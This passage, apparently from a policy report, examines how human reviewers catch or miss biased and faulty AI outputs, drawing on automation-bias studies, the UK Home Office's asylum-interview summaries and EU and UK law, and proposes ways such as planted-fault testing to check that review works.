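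A small amount of extra work can discourage people from correcting a mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to mark them. Offering a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic details did.

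This is a problem for the third premise, because organizations often adopt these tools to save time. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. If a manager counts on saving all the time staff used to spend on notes, staff will have no time left for review.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the design of the software and how accountable people are for the result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task in which correct AI advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

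### When the reviewer shares the model's assumption

Reviewers who distrust the model can still miss a bias if they share it. Suppose a summary describes a 30-year-old man who lives with his parents as "lacking independence". A reviewer who assumes that adults should leave home will probably find this accurate. Even with more time or more suspicion of AI, the reviewer might check every fact and see nothing wrong, because the man does live with his parents.

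Automation bias and shared assumptions therefore need different remedies. A reviewer with automation bias has a reason to reject the output but doesn't act on it, so greater alertness could help. A reviewer who shares the model's assumption needs information from elsewhere, perhaps from the man or a colleague who knows families like his. The two problems can look identical in an organization's records because the reviewer approves the output in both cases.

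Reviewers who override a machine can also introduce their own bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to favor the kind of applicant they already preferred. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also discusses evidence that departures from such advice may reflect racial bias, and a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that review is working. The organization has to check whether the changes were improvements.

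### Reviewers from different places see different faults

Choosing reviewers with local knowledge should help with shared assumptions, but it also affects which outputs count as biased, because a careful reviewer in one country may approve an output that an equally careful reviewer in another would reject. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* had at least three people from each of eight cultural regions judge every piece of text. In *D3CODE*, people from different regions disagreed more about text concerning social groups, including Christians, Jews, Muslims and transgender people, than about randomly chosen text. The *Jury Duty* experiment found almost no relationship between American and Chinese ratings of the same images.

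People from the same country disagree too. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tests how models answer children's questions. Three raters from each country compared the same 50 pairs of answers using written cultural guidelines, and their agreement varied by country. In *FanarGuard* (2025), people who rated how well answers fit Arabic-speaking cultures agreed only moderately, scoring 0.63 to 0.66 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest that some raters may have been uncomfortable with sensitive topics, such as LGBTQ+ rights.

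By contrast, raters in Bangladesh and Singapore agreed almost perfectly (above 0.91 on a similar scale) in *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), which asked local people whether models' answers were safe and culturally appropriate. They may have applied a standard that most people around them share, or they may have had similar backgrounds.

### What a 30% catch rate would mean

Reviewers can miss biased outputs and change outputs that were fine. As an invented example, suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and everyone agrees that 100 are biased. Reviewers catch 30% of the biased outputs and wrongly overturn 5% of the other 900.

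| | Reviewer changes it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased output | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Sound output | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are biased. Reviewers catch 30 of these and miss 70. They also change 45 of the 900 sound outputs, so only 30 of their 75 changes (40%) are needed. Among the outputs they approve, 7.6% are biased, compared with 10% before review. If reviewers fix all 30 biased outputs they catch but introduce faults into all 45 sound ones they change, the number of faulty outputs rises from 100 to 115.

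On that assumption, review reduces the total number of faulty outputs only if:

c × b > w × (1 − b)

If 10% of outputs are biased and reviewers wrongly overturn 5% of the sound ones, they must catch more than 45% of the biased outputs to correct more outputs than they wrongly overturn. If only 2% of outputs were biased, reviewers who wrongly overturned 5% of the sound ones would overturn more sound outputs than biased ones, even if they caught every biased output.

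Faults often differ in seriousness, but this count weights them equally. Leaving a sick woman without care may be much worse than giving someone else an unnecessary visit, so a council could reasonably accept some wrong changes to prevent a few serious failures. Some of the 45 changes might also be harmless rewording.

The invented catch rate is not unusually low. epocrates reports that in the test of replies to patients, only 5 to 7 of the 20 doctors (25% to 35%) dealt adequately with the errors. The errors were wrong facts and harmful omissions, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge. Reviewers may do worse on cultural assumptions, where they have less to check against.

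### Evidence that people and AI can do better together

The best evidence for human review comes from real recruiters in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analyzed 58,765 jobs handled by Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. An AI suggested 100 candidates for each job. Recruiters could view or skip these suggestions before searching for candidates themselves.

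The researchers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. For the AI alone, they calculated what this ratio would have been if the company had automatically contacted the AI's top suggestions.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
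| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.854 |

Recruiters who used the AI came closer to equal rates than the AI alone or recruiters without it. Reviewing the AI's list was only part of the reason. The ratio was 0.791 among candidates they contacted from that list and 0.876 among those they then found through their own searches. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a model's suggestions would not have the opportunity to do these additional searches.

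The comparison was not randomized because recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often based on the job's difficulty or industry. The AI's top suggestions were also slightly closer to equal for the jobs where recruiters looked at them (0.710) than for all jobs (0.699), so the mix of jobs may explain part of the benefit. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. But the search results hid names, photos and gender, so it is unclear whether recruiters had noticed a gender bias.

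AI also helped people review legal documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a court to rule without hearing from the debtor. AI assistance raised their accuracy on most requirements, including from 78% to just under 90% for the date of the last payment. Reviewers tended to rely slightly too much on the AI when it was wrong, but the benefits were larger. Unlike many judgments about culture, these requirements have answers that a reviewer can look up in the documents.

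Medical results are mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not tell which notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's help. They take this as evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, though the notes would also look the same if doctors had ignored it.

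Review works well when the error is obvious to the person checking. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a draft falsely said that a patient had received a splint and a dressing. Five of the six doctors who used the draft removed the statement, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

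*For the record* also warns that omissions can be harder to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The difference between Gemma's summaries of men and women came mostly from omissions. A social worker who had interviewed the woman might remember her delirium and chest infection and add them, but a manager who saw only the phrase "health complications" would have no obvious reason to look for them.

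## How to design human review that can change the outcome

A reviewer can restore a missing fact only by finding out what the original record contained. The UK Home Office's AI summaries of asylum interviews show how easily an organization can neglect this. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, which wants the tool suspended. Home Office specialists mark a sample of the summaries on five criteria. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, based on replies to freedom of information requests, that a summary can fail on only two of these criteria, and neither is whether it left out the most important facts.

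### Which outputs go to a person, and in what order

The cheapest plan is to review only outputs that the model flags as uncertain, but a model won't flag an assumption it doesn't detect. Reviewing a sample instead is a good way to measure a tool, but it protects individuals poorly. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that reviewers usually see sampled decisions after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no protection.

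In a sensitive application, one person should review every output before anyone acts on it. A second person can review the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as asylum refusals that depend on the applicant's credibility. Giving a second review to refusals but not grants treats a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful grant, and the organization should state that value judgment openly.

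The EDPS suggests that, when time allows, reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the model's output, as some radiologists do, because an early recommendation can influence everything they notice afterward. Someone can also use the record to see when a reviewer changed position after seeing the output and check whether the change was an improvement.

Judging first takes a lot of time. Summaries saved 23 minutes per review in the Home Office pilot, or 32% of the usual time, which implies that reviewing a transcript without one took about 72 minutes. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript before opening the summary gives up most of that saving. Illingworth slightly overstates the problem in arguing that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript, since someone who knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything. But the pilot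 didn't measure what caseworkers skipped. Judging first also doesn't help a reviewer who shares the model's assumption.

### What the reviewer sees

An explanation from the model can make review worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians' choices became less accurate.

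Links to the original record are safer, because the reviewer can use them to check the summary. The Home Office left them out of its pilot to keep the software simple, and some caseworkers said this reduced the time they saved. Links therefore seem likely to help with both accuracy and speed. But they only help reviewers check what the summary includes. To make omissions easier to find, the software could highlight the parts of the transcript that the summary didn't use.

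### Who reviews, and who can overrule

The EDPS recommends having a second person check critical decisions. The second person can review the first one's decision, which leaves time for reflection. Alternatively, both can judge without seeing each other's views, which prevents the first opinion from influencing the second. Separate judgments are better for finding cultural assumptions, provided that the two people know different things. Two London graduates who share an assumption will agree, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

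Nationality is a poor guide to what a reviewer knows. Someone who left a country 30 years ago may not know how people there speak now. An asylum applicant from a persecuted minority may also have good reason to fear a reviewer from the majority. The organization should ask reviewers about their language, region and experience, and let the applicant object to a particular reviewer. For languages with few reviewers, an adviser can answer a specific question without learning the applicant's name.

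When reviewers disagree, each should write down their conclusion and the passages that support it before they discuss the case. If readers who know one region keep objecting to the same phrase in summaries, the tool is probably at fault.

Reviewers must also be able to change the result in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to decide how much support unemployed people received. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to check automated debt notices had targets for how many they issued. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog discussing early British guidance, adds that reviewers must be confident they can override a system without being penalized.

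The software should require as much effort to accept an output as to reject it. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each one they rejected. Asking reviewers for a short reason in both cases would reduce the incentive to accept.

### How the affected person appeals

The applicant may be the only person who knows what a summary has left out, but they can't challenge a mistake in it unless they know it exists. Although applicants can correct the record of their interview, Illingworth reports that they never see the summary, and a minister confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them about the use of AI.

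A better process would give the applicant the summary and the transcript, in a language they read, and allow time for corrections before the decision. An appeal should go to a different reviewer, who reads the transcript before seeing the summary or the first decision. These steps require translators and legal advice, and they add delay. They can't replace earlier review, because some people will be too frightened or too ill to complain.

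### How to tell whether review works

Airports test security staff by having software insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage at unpredictable times. Staff learn immediately whether they missed one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions.

The Home Office could put known faults into summaries of closed asylum cases and mix these with caseworkers' ordinary work, removing the test cases before they could affect anyone. People from the relevant communities should write some of the faults, and some test summaries should be sound, so that a reviewer who rejects everything doesn't score well. Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 faults, or 70% (95% confidence interval 58% to 80%). They might have caught 27 of 30 wrong dates but only 15 of 30 missing explanations of local customs, a serious weakness that the overall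 figure wouldn't show.

Second readings of real cases can find faults that nobody thought to include in planted cases. For each one, someone who has seen neither the summary nor the decision reads the transcript and lists the facts that matter. The Home Office's own checks show why sample size matters. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, and that 22% of those summaries failed the first check. Specialists then gave 56 summaries a second check, and 30 failed.

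If the sample was random, the true failure rate at the first check was probably between 17% and 28%. That is well above the pilot's 9%, though the two checks may have used different standards. The sample is also too small to compare groups of applicants. If it were spread evenly over 20 nationalities, it would include about ten summaries for each, and no failures in ten is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

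Many organizations would first check the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time, an override rate of 5%. Either of the two hypothetical teams below could have that rate. Each team reviewed 1,000 outputs, 50 of which were faulty.

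| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs changed | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty outputs corrected | 45 | 3 |
| Sound outputs changed | 5 | 47 |

Both teams override 5% of outputs, but Team A corrects nearly every fault, while Team B does about as well as picking outputs at random. Only planted cases or second readings can distinguish them.

Comparing override rates by group can warn of a problem. Suppose reviewers change 8% of summaries for Iranian applicants and 2% for Eritreans. The tool may be worse at summarizing Iranian interviews, or the reviewers may know less about Eritrea and miss more errors in those summaries. Second readings of summaries from both groups would show which explanation is right.

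The organization should decide in advance what result will lead it to withdraw the tool, and who must act on it. For example, it could suspend the tool if second readers find that more than 5% of cases, overall or in any large group, have an omission that could affect the decision. Without such a rule, managers can treat each bad result as a reason for further monitoring. The Home Office kept using its tool after 22% of the sampled summaries failed their first check.

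### Proposals for proving that review works

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the job. The EDPS makes organizations responsible for the last condition because targets and pressure from managers influence what reviewers try to do. It also calls for regular outside audits and standard measures of how well oversight works.

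The paper draws on the legal scholar Johann Laux's approach of institutionalized distrust, which assumes that a system's overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Organizations would have to justify using the system, rotate its overseers, have several people share decisions and limit each body's powers. They would also have to publish how their oversight performed in tests, and people could challenge them in court. The EDPS cautions that this may not work where an organization's norms are biased, since the rotating overseers may all share those norms.

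Ben Green proposes more demanding requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argues that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. The policies also make faulty systems appear safe and let agencies blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

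Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, since an agency can run planted-case tests and an asylum applicant can't. The main difficulty is deciding how much proof is enough. A very strict standard could keep a worse existing process in place, so agencies should run the same tests on that process.

Some proposals give affected communities a formal role. The EDPS wants them to have "a seat at the table" when organizations design and introduce these systems. Open Rights Group (2026) calls for mandatory consultation with civil society before any future use of AI in the asylum system, with published findings and an independent review. A stronger proposal would give a paid panel from these communities the right to see test results, choose some of the planted faults and require a public response when it recommends suspending the tool.

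### Cost, delay and tokenism

Good review takes a lot of time, but checking a useful sample takes much less than checking everything twice. The Home Office's caseload is about 17,500 a month, according to Open Rights Group figures cited by Illingworth. At 72 minutes each, second readings of 5% of transcripts would take about 1,050 hours a month. If the tool really saves 23 minutes per case, it saves about 6,700 hours a month, so the second readings would use roughly a sixth of the saving. Second readings of every case would take about 21,000 hours, three times the saving.

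Delay is a serious objection because applicants wait for a decision without knowing whether they can stay. A caseworker could grant a strong claim immediately and reserve the extra steps for likely refusals. Skipping checks may only postpone the delay. The UK's borders inspector (ICIBI) reported in *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* that the Home Office had sacrificed routine quality checks for productivity, and warned that this could lead to more appeals.

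The summaries also haven't visibly shortened the wait so far. EIN cites an Open Rights Group analysis in which average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing or policy changes could explain the slowdown, so the analysis doesn't show that the tool caused it.

Community panels can easily become symbolic. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Giving a panel formal powers and publishing its advice would help, but its membership also matters. Prominent members of a community may be older, male or hostile to the people who most need protection. A woman fleeing a forced marriage might not want the leaders of her community association to influence how officials interpret her account. Panels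 should therefore help set the rules and tests but not see individual cases.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

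These duties don't apply yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, and the regulation that does so entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses in hiring, public services and asylum. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for a second group of high-risk systems, mainly parts of regulated products.

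*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that the EU AI Act only partly supports fair oversight. The Act gives too little guidance on how organizations should arrange review and none on how long review should continue. An organization could therefore comply with Article 14 and still have reviewers who rarely catch a biased output.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions for contracts, decisions authorized by law and explicit consent, with safeguards such as human intervention.

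Article 22 can still apply when a person makes the final decision. In the Schufa case, lenders used a German credit agency's automated scores to decide on loans. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It's uncertain whether this reasoning would cover a summary, because a summary doesn't score the person or recommend a decision.

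The UK's replacement for Article 22 took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, interprets this to mean that the reviewer must have suitable training, consider the relevant facts and be able to change the decision before it takes effect. These requirements apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. The guidance was a draft dated March 2026, so organizations should look for a final version before relying on its details.

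If a decision is solely automated, the person affected has the right to get information about it, contest it and have a human review it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, also a draft, gives organizations a month to respond, or up to three months in complex cases. But these rights don't apply if human involvement was meaningful. An organization that says its staff make every decision is also claiming that it doesn't owe people these safeguards, which is a good reason to ask for evidence of what the staff do.

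The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers decide every asylum claim and that its AI tools only help them find their way through interviews and policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If the caseworkers' involvement were not meaningful, the decisions would count as solely automated. UK law allows such decisions only under narrow conditions when they are based on sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions, and most asylum claims involve such data. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded in March 2026 that the Home Office's use of the tools was probably unlawful, partly because applicants may be unable to correct inaccurate summaries.

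### One asylum summary, from interview to appeal

Take the applicant who calls the same man both "my brother" and "my uncle's son". Suppose he says at questions 14 and 52 that this man hid him from the police, and explains at question 53 that people in his village call a cousin a brother. The model's summary leaves out the explanation. A complete review could go as follows.

1. The caseworker reads the transcript before opening the summary, and writes down who hid the applicant, what is unclear and whether the account seems credible.
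2. The caseworker opens the summary, which says that the applicant gave two different accounts. Links lead to questions 14 and 52. The caseworker reads on to question 53, corrects the summary and records the omission as a fault that could have affected the decision.
3. The applicant and his lawyer receive the transcript and the corrected summary, and have ten days to respond. If the caseworker had missed question 53, they could point it out now.
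4. The caseworker is unsure about the explanation and asks an adviser who knows the dialect whether "brother" can mean a cousin. The adviser replies that it can in villages, but less often in the capital. The caseworker records the whole answer, including the doubt.
5. The caseworker is inclined to refuse the claim for another reason, a disputed date. A second official reads the transcript without seeing the summary or the first opinion. The two disagree, so both written opinions go to a senior official who has no target for closing cases.
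6. The senior official decides, citing the transcript and not the summary. If the decision is a refusal, the applicant receives the reasons and both versions of the summary, and can appeal to a tribunal independent of the Home Office.
7. The team that monitors the tool searches other summaries for words about relatives. If it finds that the same fault is common, it suspends the tool for interviews in that language and looks again at earlier refusals.

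Several people could have caught the mistake, and at least one of them did not depend on the summary. But the summary saved the caseworker little or no time, and it introduced a contradiction that wasn't in the interview.

### When to do without the model

If adequate review takes more time than the tool saves, the organization should not use the tool for that task. This is likely when the reviewer has to read the whole transcript to find what the summary left out, and the transcript is short enough to read. A summary may still be useful to someone who has already read the transcript and needs a reminder before writing the decision.

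An organization should also not use a model if it can't find reviewers who understand the people concerned, or if reviewers keep missing planted faults after training. Some uses are wrong no matter how good the review is. The EDPS gives the example of software that supposedly recognizes job applicants' emotions, which it thinks employers should reject outright.

A simpler tool can sometimes do most of what a language model would be used for. Software could search an asylum interview for mentions of relatives, dates and places, and show the caseworker those passages in the applicant's own words. It could miss a passage, but it would not write a new account of the interview for the caseworker to rely on.
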